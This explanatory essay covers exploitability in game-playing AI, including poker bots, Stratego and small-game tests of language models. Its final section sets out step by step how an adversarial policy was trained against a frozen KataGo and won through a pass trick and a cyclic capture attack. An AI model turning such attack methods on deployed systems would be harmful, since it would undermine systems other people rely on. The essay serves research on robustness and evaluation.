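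So in limit hold'em, a designer could lower exploitability almost to zero and verify the result. Beating professionals had been a much weaker test. In 2008, Polaris became the first program to win a meaningful limit match against professionals, but later calculations showed it was hundreds of times as exploitable as Cepheus.

### A smaller model of a larger game

No-limit hold'em has far too many decision points for any computer to store a running total for each. Until about 2016, the best programs therefore relied on *abstraction*, which means merging similar situations to make a smaller game, solving that game, and playing its solution in the full one. Card abstraction groups hands with similar strength and potential to improve. Bet abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot, so the program has to translate any other bet into one of these.

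CFR's guarantee then applies only to the small game. An opponent in the full game has options that the small game leaves out. The program has to play every hand in a group the same way, so an opponent who looks at the exact cards can tell when this is a mistake and take advantage. The opponent can also bet amounts that the program translates badly, as the professionals did against Claudico.

### Local Best Response

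An exact best response to a no-limit program is infeasible to compute, for the same reason that an exact solution is. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces a substitute that takes little compute, called Local Best Response. It plays poker against the tested program, can look up that program's strategy but not its cards, and plans only one action ahead.

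At the start of a hand, Local Best Response assigns equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold. Each time the program acts, Local Best Response looks up how likely the program was to take that action with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. There are only 1,326 pairs of cards, so it can do this without abstraction.

On its own turn, it compares folding, calling and a list of bets, on the assumption that after this action neither player will bet again. Let $P$ be the pot, $k$ the amount it must add to call, and $w_0$ its chance of winning against all the hands the program may hold, which it finds by dealing out every possible set of remaining cards. For a raise of $a$, let $f$ be the probability that the program folds, and $w$ the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. Folding is worth 0, and the other options are worth

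$$U(\text{call}) = w_0 P - (1 - w_0)k,$$

$$U(\text{raise } a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w(P + a) - (1-w)(k + a)\,].$$

For example, suppose the pot is 10 and there is nothing to call. Local Best Response wins half the time against the hands the program may hold, so checking is worth 5. If Local Best Response bets 10, the program folds half its hands, and Local Best Response wins 40% of the time against the rest. Betting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6, so Local Best Response bets because 6 is more than 5.

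Local Best Response's average winnings over many hands are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error, because it is a legal strategy and no legal strategy can win more on average than the best response. A full best response would also plan for later bets, so the program's true exploitability may be much higher.

How far Local Best Response underestimates exploitability can depend on when it is allowed to bet. Against a program that always calls, the best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting until all the cards are out and then betting everything when it is ahead. Local Best Response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two betting rounds, it won 49.

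### What the tournament results concealed

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in 2016, and the other two were versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. They added a fifth program that used no card abstraction but modelled only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in. The table gives the average winnings of Local Best Response in mBB per hand. In the last two columns, Local Best Response could bet only in the final two rounds.

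| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2013** | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| **Hyperborean 2014** | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| **Slumbot 2016** | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| **Act1 2016** | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| **No card abstraction** | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Allowing for sampling error, each of the four tournament programs lost at least 3,180 mBB per hand to Local Best Response, or more than three big blinds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mBB per hand. In each match among the top three programs of 2016, the margin was less than 24 mBB per hand. Even when Local Best Response could only fold or call, it won at least 400 mBB per hand from each program.

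The middle column isolates the effect of card abstraction. Pot-sized and all-in bets are almost always among the sizes these programs know, so there was nothing to mistranslate, and the programs still lost between 2.6 and 4 big blinds per hand. The fifth program uses a finer card abstraction but a coarser set of bets, which moved much of the weakness from the cards to the bets. An exact best response limited to the program's own bet sizes wins only 90 mBB per hand, but Local Best Response won 2,403 once it could choose from 56 sizes. A smoother way of translating bets reduced this only to about 1,980.

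The competition had ranked programs by their winnings against each other. The leading entrants were all approximations of equilibrium, built in much the same way, and none of them searched for the others' mistakes, so their huge weaknesses never affected the results. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to Local Best Response. These losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, so Act1 may not be the less exploitable of the two. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, did not take part in the test, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its creators had removed much of its randomness to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

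The designer of any system with a high leaderboard score could be in the same position. But Local Best Response knew each program's exact probabilities for every hand, which no human opponent does, so three big blinds per hand is not a forecast of what a person would win. The professionals who beat Claudico, a program of the same general type, won 92 mBB per hand from it over two weeks.

### Re-solving the hand during play

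Lisý and Bowling thought that only a "substantial paradigm shift" would produce a close approximation of equilibrium in no-limit hold'em. That shift came within months, with programs that solve the rest of a hand while playing it. By the later betting rounds, the rest of the game is small enough to solve using exact cards and the opponent's actual bet.

The rest of a hand can't be solved on its own, because the right way to play it depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how the opponent has played so far. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. Suppose player 2 has already chosen in secret, and player 1 solves the rest of the game by assuming that player 2 chose uniformly at random, as in equilibrium. Every throw then earns 0 on average, so "always rock" counts as a solution. But it has exploitability 1, because an opponent who expects it can throw paper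 and win every time.

The remedy is to limit what the opponent can gain from any choice already made. Player 1 works out in advance that no throw should earn player 2 more than 0, and looks for a strategy that keeps all three throws at or below that limit, which only the uniform strategy does. Poker programs do the same for each pair of cards the opponent might hold. They record what the opponent could expect to win with that pair under the original plan, and require that the new solution not raise that amount for any pair. If these values are right, re-solving cannot make the program more exploitable than its original plan, and the finer model of the game usually makes it less exploitable.

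Libratus computed a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance. From the third betting round on, it replaced this with a more detailed strategy, which it recomputed whenever the opponent bet an amount outside its model, so it did not have to round those bets the way Claudico had. DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, also beat professionals but did not compute a full strategy in advance. At every decision, it computed a new solution by looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of the positions where it stopped.

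In tests under several settings, Local Best Response lost more than 350 mBB per hand to DeepStack, whereas it had won three big blinds per hand from some earlier programs. Re-solving had therefore probably fixed the most obvious weaknesses. The result doesn't set an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability, though, because Local Best Response's winnings can depend heavily on which bet sizes it may use. Against the program without card abstraction, it lost 536 mBB per hand with only two bet sizes but won 2,403 with more.

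### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Local Best Response was designed for poker, and its assumption that nobody bets again has no equivalent in most games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an environment with some randomness in it, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the strategy that earns the most. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When the game has hidden information, the search draws the hidden cards from their exact probabilities given the tested program's strategy.

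In small games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the learned exploiter found between 86% and almost 100% of it. Its results varied more in two-player hold'em against three very simple strategies. It found all the possible winnings against a player who always folds and 99% against one who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. Local Best Response found 99% against the caller, whose behaviour matches the method's built-in assumption, and 65% against the random player.

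The chess results show most clearly that an attack can fail even when the program is beatable. Timbers and colleagues trained a program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learns board games by self-play. Their exploiter beat an early version of the program but won no games against later ones. The later versions were not especially strong, since the chess program Stockfish could beat even the final one on all but Stockfish's lower settings. The researchers attribute the failure to the exploiter starting from scratch and losing every game, which gave it no signal about what to improve. In Go, the same method found a way to beat a much stronger program.

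The learned approach also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc hold'em, computing an exact best response took 30 millionths of a second, while learning one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. The Go and chess experiments each needed 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Timbers and colleagues recommend exact computation wherever it is feasible. But their method works for almost any two-player zero-sum game, and the amount of training the exploiter needs is a rough measure of how hard the weakness is to find, which the exact figure doesn't provide.

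A trained exploiter can reveal weaknesses that a near-perfect opponent does not. In Leduc hold'em, an almost unexploitable strategy won only about 30% as much against a badly trained program as a best response would have. An equilibrium strategy profits from an opponent's mistakes only incidentally, so a system that loses modestly to it may still have a serious weakness.

A designer can also include learned exploiters in training. *ApproxED* (2023) does this for games with a continuous range of actions. It trains best responses alongside the players' strategies and adjusts the strategies to reduce what those responses gain. The method outperformed earlier ones in the games it covers, but like any learned test, it is limited to the exploitability that the trained opponents find.

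### An exact comparison of training methods

CFR in its original form visits every decision point, so for larger games researchers train neural networks to generalise from the positions they were trained on. The simplest way is a *policy gradient* method, which has the network play against itself and makes the actions that led to better results more likely. For years specialists distrusted this approach in games with hidden information, because if both sides keep switching to the best reply to each other, they can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and end up with a strategy as exploitable as the game allows.

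Researchers therefore built neural versions of algorithms that are proven to converge. One family is based on *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Another is based on *double oracle*, which keeps a pool of strategies and repeatedly finds the pool's equilibrium mixture and adds a best response to that mixture. A third adapts CFR.

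It was hard to tell which of these worked, because most papers reported either exploitability in very small games such as Leduc hold'em or match results in larger ones. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) object that match results can be circular and that very small games test a different skill from large ones. Success in a very small game depends on getting the probabilities at a handful of decision points almost exactly right, whereas in a large game a program must play well in positions it has never seen.

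They wrote fast code to compute exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million decision points each. One is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. They then compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, trying 50 settings of each algorithm in each game and re-running the best five with fresh random seeds.

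None of the specialised methods outperformed the three general policy gradient methods, one of which, PPO, is standard throughout reinforcement learning. The fictitious-play method came close to them or matched them in a few cases. The double-oracle method had only scattered successes, and the CFR-based method was not competitive in any of the games. The successful methods all reward the strategy for staying random and limit how far it can move in one step, which damps the circling.

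Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. Four of the five games are similar, the study tested only one algorithm from each specialised family although dozens of variants exist, and every run stopped at 10 million steps. Samuel Sokota, a co-author, had also helped to invent one of the three winning methods, but the equal tuning effort for every algorithm and the published code partly address the concern about possible bias. There is also theoretical support. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method can approach an equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The proof covers a slightly altered game, with a term that stabilises the players' strategies, and guarantees that some strategy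 reached during self-play will be close to equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one.

Designers may therefore not need exotic algorithms to achieve low exploitability. But the comparison was possible only because the games were small enough to compute exploitability exactly.

### Stratego, where nobody can compute the answer

Stratego is far too large for such checks. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. The re-solving methods from poker have to track every possibility, so they cannot handle this much hidden information. DeepMind's program DeepNash did not reach the level of the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepNash would cost at least $3 million at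 2025 prices.

Sokota and colleagues trained their own program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000. It learns through self-play, using a policy gradient method that starts with a strong push towards randomness and large update steps, then reduces both. When they reduced the push too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays out the candidate moves, and makes one more small training update for that decision alone.

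A penalty keeps this update close to the strategy from training. Without the penalty, the program's rating against a fixed reference opponent fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had with no search. The search had been finding moves that worked only against the program's own way of playing.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely reuse any weakness he found. He also earned $100 for each win on top of a fixed fee. In Barrage, a shorter version of the game with eight pieces a side, he played 50 games against Ataraxos without search and lost 21 to 26, with 3 draws. He then played 50 more against the full program and lost by a wider margin, 14 to 31 with 5 draws, although he had learned something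 about how it arranged its pieces.

These matches come closer to testing exploitability than most, because the human knew he was playing a fixed strategy and had an incentive to study it. DeepNash did worse when its opponents knew they were playing a program. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website where its opponents did not know this. At the 2023 world championship, where they did, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. The championship players were also much stronger, so this knowledge can explain only part of the difference.

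Even so, 20 games is very few for someone looking for a flaw by hand. Niemeijer could not look up the program's probabilities, as Local Best Response does, or play millions of practice games against it, as a learned exploiter would. The result is good evidence that even an expert cannot quickly find a way to beat Ataraxos, but it does not measure the program's exploitability.

### Language models in small games

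Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to language models. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including Leduc hold'em and the simpler three-card Kuhn poker. CFR+ can compute a near-exact equilibrium for games this small, so the researchers could compare each model's play with the equilibrium at every decision. After each action, they also asked the model, in a separate query, to estimate how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden states was.

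Against an equilibrium opponent, the stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A player who ignored everything the opponent did would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23. Kingston and colleagues also found that in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy varies its action with the situation, the model's action never varied. One model, for example, ignored its situation completely in Kuhn poker.

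Some of this came from how the researchers ran the models. With the usual setting for repeatable output, a model always gives its most likely answer, which rules out deliberate randomisation. When they allowed a little randomness, the number of combinations with completely unresponsive play fell from 16 to 5 of the 46 that could be compared. The strategy an opponent faces therefore depends on the prompt and sampling settings as well as the model. The three models are small by current standards, and Kingston and colleagues make no claim about language models in general.

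Their scores measure distance from one particular equilibrium, not exploitability. A model can be far from that equilibrium and lose nothing if its actions are equally good or belong to another equilibrium. It can also be close on average and still make one serious mistake that an opponent can provoke repeatedly. In games this small, testers could measure exploitability directly. Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, so a tester could estimate a model's action probabilities at each one by repeated sampling, then compute the best response to them in a fraction of a second.

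## What a safe strategy gives up against weak opponents

Against a caller who always folds, balanced play in the bluffing game earns 0.75 per hand, while constant bluffing would earn 1. The argument from poker holds only if this loss is acceptable, which depends partly on whether a player can recover some of it without becoming easy to beat.

### Mistakes that pay automatically

An equilibrium strategy profits from some of an opponent's mistakes without adjusting to them. Suppose the caller calls half of all bets and the bettor checks a sure winner. Betting would have earned the bettor 1.5 on average, but checking earns 1, so the caller gains 0.5.

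The balanced bettor, however, gains nothing extra from an opponent who always folds, because balanced bluffing makes calling and folding equally good for that opponent. In general, an opponent loses to an equilibrium strategy only by taking actions that are not best responses to it. An opponent who mixes best responses in the wrong proportions loses nothing unless the other player departs from equilibrium to exploit the mistake.

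Against weak opponents, an equilibrium strategy can win much less than a best response. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports results in Leduc hold'em against 12 flawed opponents, built by distorting an equilibrium strategy only where it already chose at random between actions. A best response would win between 0.15 and 1.26 big blinds per hand from these opponents. The equilibrium strategy's results ranged from a loss of 0.047 big blinds per hand to a win of 0.041.

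Most weak players make both kinds of mistake, but a safe strategy's automatic profit can still be small. In limit hold'em, a near-equilibrium program won 93 thousandths of a small bet per hand against A60, a program from a failed experiment by Johanson and colleagues, while a counter-strategy tuned to A60 won 2,170 thousandths.

### When the model of the opponent is wrong

To win more against a weak opponent, a player needs to estimate the opponent's strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* describes a program that forms this estimate by combining a precomputed equilibrium strategy with the action frequencies it observes. The program keeps recomputing a best response to the estimate.

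A best response treats the model of the opponent as exact. If the bettor in the bluffing game estimates that the caller calls 49% of bets, when 50% would be balanced, the best response is to bluff with every empty hand. This earns an extra 0.005 per hand if the estimate is right, but exposes the bettor to a loss of 0.25 per hand if the caller starts calling every time.

The same thing happened in limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands to model each program, yet the counter-strategy tuned to A60 lost to all seven other programs it played, by between 305 and 701 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Even small differences between programs mattered. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The counter-strategy tuned to one of them won 106 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, but the counter-strategy tuned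 to the other won only 75 against that same program.

Poker players who fold do not show their cards, so a model of an opponent built from hands that reach a showdown leaves out every fold. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that this bias remains however many hands the player watches. An opponent who folds too many strong hands can have the same overall folding rate as one who folds too many weak hands, though the best replies to them differ. Guo's remedy is to play some hands so that they reach a showdown unless the opponent folds, using only strategies whose worst case stays within a set limit. Any hand the opponent does not show must then be a fold, and the player can use the odds of the deal to work out which kinds of hand are missing. If an opponent should hold a strong hand 500 times and shows one only 450 times, it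 folded the other 50.

In simulations with a million hands, this method let Guo guarantee about 43% more profit against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round than using the public actions alone did. It assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

Some errors can be predicted without watching a particular opponent. Psychologically realistic models are often built on the assumption that people choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) shows that exploiting such people is hard because their errors change with the strategy they face. A strategy that is a best response to the errors it provokes can earn less than ordinary equilibrium play. Finding the best strategy is computationally intractable in general, though one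 variant of CFR did better than equilibrium play in the paper's tests.

An opponent may also deliberately give the AI a false model of its play, by playing badly for a while and then exploiting the AI's response. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats deception and accidental modelling errors as separate problems and criticises most earlier methods for handling only one.

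### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model $m$ with probability $p$ on each hand and otherwise plays as well as possible. The player then looks for the strategy $x$ that does best under this assumption:

$$\max_x \left[\, p\,u(x, m) + (1-p)\min_y u(x, y) \,\right].$$

This gives an equilibrium strategy when $p = 0$ and a best response to the model when $p = 1$. In practice, the designer adds a hidden coin toss at the start of the game to decide whether the opponent must follow the model, then solves the altered game with CFR or a similar algorithm.

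For any $p$ above zero, no strategy at least as safe as $x$ can win more against the model. Such a strategy would have a higher first term and a second term at least as high, so $x$ would not maximise the sum.

In the bluffing game, if the model is a caller who always folds, the compromise simply switches from balanced play to constant bluffing when $p$ rises above one half. Every 0.01 gained from the folding caller adds 0.01 to the bettor's exploitability. Real poker has many more decisions, and exploiting some mistakes adds much less to a player's exploitability than exploiting others for the same gain.

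Johanson and colleagues plotted this trade-off for two opponents by varying $p$. Both curves bend sharply, so giving up a little of the winnings against the model removes most of the exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found the same shape in Leduc hold'em. Against an opponent who called far too often, $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. A similarly safe strategy could gain almost nothing against a milder opponent.

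For their full test, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ for each opponent so that the response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, measured in a simplified version of the game. The table gives each response's winnings in the full game, in the same unit, against the program it was built for.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted response | Best response to the model |
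|---|---|---|---|
| **A60** | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| **A80** | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| **PsOpti6** | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| **PsOpti4** | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| **S1399** | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| **S1239** | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| **S2298** | 17 | 31 | 33 |

Against the opponent it was built to play, each restricted response won more than the near-equilibrium program did. The restricted responses did less well when their model of the opponent was wrong. Against the seven other programs, the restricted response to A60 won an average of 7, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium program. But the ordinary best response to A60 lost an average of 472 in those matches.

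A player can also keep several responses and learn during a match which one works. Johanson and colleagues gave an algorithm four responses and had it switch between them according to their results. They tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two independently written programs that none of the responses had been built for. It beat these programs by more than the near-equilibrium program did when it used restricted responses, but did poorly when it used ordinary best responses.

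### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can go on losing for as long as its model is wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that any attempt to exploit an opponent must put the game value at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, then disproved their own conjecture. Their idea was to keep a running total of what the opponent's mistakes have already given away, and to risk no more than that. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) sets out the method in detail and adapts it. One version, "risk what you've won in expectation", works like this:

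1. Start with a budget of zero.
2. Before each hand, choose the strategy that does best against the current model among those with exploitability no greater than the budget.
3. After the hand, look at the opponent's cards and actions. Work out what the chosen strategy would earn on average if the opponent had made those choices but played perfectly in every other situation.
4. Add the difference between this figure and the game value to the budget, which may go up or down.

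In the bluffing game, the caller's game value is 0.25. Suppose the caller starts with balanced play and the bettor checks a winner. A bettor who does this but otherwise plays perfectly leaves the caller an average of 0.5 per hand, so the budget rises to 0.25. Calling every bet has an exploitability of 0.25, so the caller can now do it for one hand without risking more than the budget. If the bettor makes another mistake by bluffing into this certain call, the budget rises to 0.5. If the bettor instead bets a winner or checks an empty hand, the budget drops to zero and the caller returns to balanced play.

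The budget never becomes negative, which gives the guarantee. Over any number of rounds $T$, the player's average total is at least what equilibrium play would have secured:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t)\right] \;\ge\; T v,$$

whatever the opponent does. Lucky winnings don't count towards the budget. Suppose a player throws uniformly at random in rock-paper-scissors, then always throws rock after a win because it is "playing with house money". An opponent who knows this throws paper after losing, and comes out ahead on average.

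The guarantee requires a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy and enough information after each hand to recognise the opponent's mistakes. Those mistakes must also lower the opponent's expected payoff against an equilibrium strategy. No such mistake is possible in rock-paper-scissors, because every throw is a best response to uniform play. The balanced bettor also cannot safely exploit a caller who always folds, so a player who insists on this guarantee gives up the extra 0.25 per hand.

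Exact equilibria are also unavailable in large games. The 2023 adaptation therefore starts from an approximate equilibrium strategy and guarantees only that it will do no worse than that strategy's worst case. If the starting strategy is badly exploitable, the guarantee is weak. In tests on enlarged versions of three-card Kuhn poker, two versions of the method improved on the starting strategy against all four types of opponent, including one that played at random for 100 hands and then played a best response for 900. Another version, which saved its budget for the end of the match, did worse against that opponent than never exploiting.

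### Three systems from 2026

Li and Huang's system, published in July, chooses the $p$ of a restricted response as evidence comes in. It groups similar decisions together and compares how often the opponent takes each action with the equilibrium frequency. It treats a difference as real only when a confidence interval that stays valid under repeated checking lies clearly above or below the equilibrium frequency. It then solves for a response using the smallest difference consistent with the data, and computes that response's exploitability exactly. It plays the response only if that exploitability is within a fixed limit.

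The tests used Leduc hold'em, a larger version of Leduc, and a small form of Liar's Dice. In the main Leduc test, with 24 opponents, 800 hands per match and an exploitability limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the system gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over the game value by the end of the match. A best response with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169. A simpler system that tossed a coin to choose between equilibrium play and a best response to the same model gained 0.227, but at its worst was exploitable for 2.04 chips per hand. Keeping $p$ fixed at 0.5 gained 0.193 and happened to stay within the limit. Adjusting $p$ therefore added little to the winnings here, and the system's main advantage is that it enforces the limit.

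That limit greatly reduced the system's losses against a test opponent that first played badly, then switched to a best response once the system had adapted to exploit that play. The system lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while a version without the limit lost 1.25.

Such caution slows learning. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a rise in one frequency from 10% to 28% takes about a thousand observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of decisions. Of 12 opponents with small, spread-out errors, the system began to exploit one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. The guarantee is also weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's, because an opponent could in principle win 0.15 chips on every hand forever. The exact exploitability check, which takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, is infeasible in no-limit hold'em.

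StratFormer (April) and *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, May 2026) use neural networks that read the record of earlier hands. StratFormer first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learns to imitate best responses, but its training pulls it back towards equilibrium against opponents with few weaknesses. In Leduc poker, it gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play against 12 flawed opponents it had not met in training. Most of this gain came from one opponent who raised wildly, and the average over the other 11 was 0.041. Against one opponent who called somewhat too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, perhaps because it bluffed someone who rarely folded.

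AlphaExploitem trains against past versions of itself and a set of hand-written weak players, such as one who almost always raises and one who almost always folds. In Leduc, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the network, these figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half the winnings came from adapting to the opponent. In Kuhn poker, it won only 0.10 from new opponents with the earlier hands and 0.03 without them. The weak players were cruder than StratFormer's opponents, so the two systems' results are not comparable.

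Both teams tested safety by playing their system against an equilibrium strategy, and both systems lost only a little. This is weak evidence of safety, because an exploitable strategy can also do well against an equilibrium. In the bluffing game, a bettor who always bluffs earns the full 0.75 from a balanced caller and still has an exploitability of 0.25. Because the games are small, both teams could instead have computed a best response to their system's play, at least for a fixed record of earlier hands. Nearly all the test opponents also kept to a fixed strategy, so the results provide little evidence about opponents who set traps.

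### How many opponents have to adapt

People who favour judging systems by their average performance point out that most opponents never come close to a best response. In a University of Alberta thesis, Davis (2015) objects that exploitability ignores how likely the worst case is, and cites extensive evidence that it can be a poor guide to results against actual opponents. On this view, a deployed system mostly meets ordinary users, and protecting it against a rare attacker makes it serve all of them less well, as when a language model refuses harmless requests.

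The opposing view is that an opponent could find and exploit any fixed departure from a balanced strategy. If a designer has seen only weak opponents, those opponents may not yet have had a reason to try.

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a departure from equilibrium gains $g$ per hand against ordinary opponents and loses $L$ per hand against those who find the best response. If a share $q$ of opponents do find it, the departure pays on average when

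$$(1-q)\,g > qL, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

For constant bluffing against callers who always fold unless they adapt, $g$ and $L$ are both 0.25, so the departure does better on average than the safe strategy if fewer than half the callers adapt. The restricted response to A60 gained 489 more than near-equilibrium play. If its worst loss in the full game is about 100, as in the simplified game, it does better on average unless more than 83% of opponents adapt. The response to the much stronger S2298 gained only 14 for a similar risk, so it stops doing better once about 12% adapt.

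If a designer knows the share $q$ of adaptive opponents, restricted Nash response with $p = 1 - q$ gives the highest possible average, because its formula is the same weighted sum. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends this kind of reasoning to games with more players and games that are not zero-sum, where it gives each opponent a separate probability of following the model.

Average performance is therefore the better guide when losses are small and few opponents adapt, as in casual low-stakes poker. Worst-case performance matters more as $L$ grows. If one successful attack loses a thousand times what a normal interaction gains, one attacker in a thousand users is enough to cancel the benefit. If a single loss would be ruinous, the designer should first limit $L$ and then look for the best average within that limit.

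The share of adaptive opponents is also hard to estimate in advance, because it depends on the strategy itself. Opponents have more reason to look for a larger weakness, and they may have had less to gain when past records were collected.

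## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple attacks

Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no chance and no hidden information, and self-play has produced programs that play it far better than any human. Millions of games of self-play can still leave such a program with weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, in almost every game, even though human amateurs could easily beat that opponent.

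KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then follows the promising moves further ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines. With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

### Training an adversary against a frozen program

An *adversarial policy* is a strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned a two-player contest through self-play. The policies could often win just by provoking small changes in the robots' movements. But the robots performed below human level, so they may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues,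 2023) used KataGo to test whether much greater skill removes the problem.

Their attacker can show KataGo's network any position and see the output, but cannot see the network's internal weights. KataGo itself stays frozen throughout. The training resembles self-play with three changes:

1. The adversary plays against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learns only from its own moves.
2. When the adversary's search considers how KataGo might reply, it takes the reply from KataGo's network instead of its own.
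3. The opponent gets harder in stages. The adversary starts against an early version of KataGo with no search, moves on to later versions as it begins to win, and finally faces more and more search.

The adversary starts from random weights, which encourages it to explore odd strategies. Unlike the chess exploiter built by Timbers and colleagues, it can learn even from a lost game, because it also learns to predict things like who will own each point on the board.

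A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary first won through something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary for this attack took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and the attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary found a more serious weakness.

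### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The *cyclic attack* goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
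2. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, while holding enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once.

An amateur would easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. But KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

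With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. The value of the game is zero if each player takes each colour equally often. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is therefore at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, close to the maximum of 1. The researchers estimated that the adversary used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers this figure to 10%.

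The adversary is a poor Go player. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare in real games as players get stronger.

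More search helps KataGo only up to a point. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers examined ten games that KataGo lost after making its decisive mistake with 1,600 visits, and in eight of them 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But an adversary trained against more search sets traps that take more moves to play out. In five positions from games it won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

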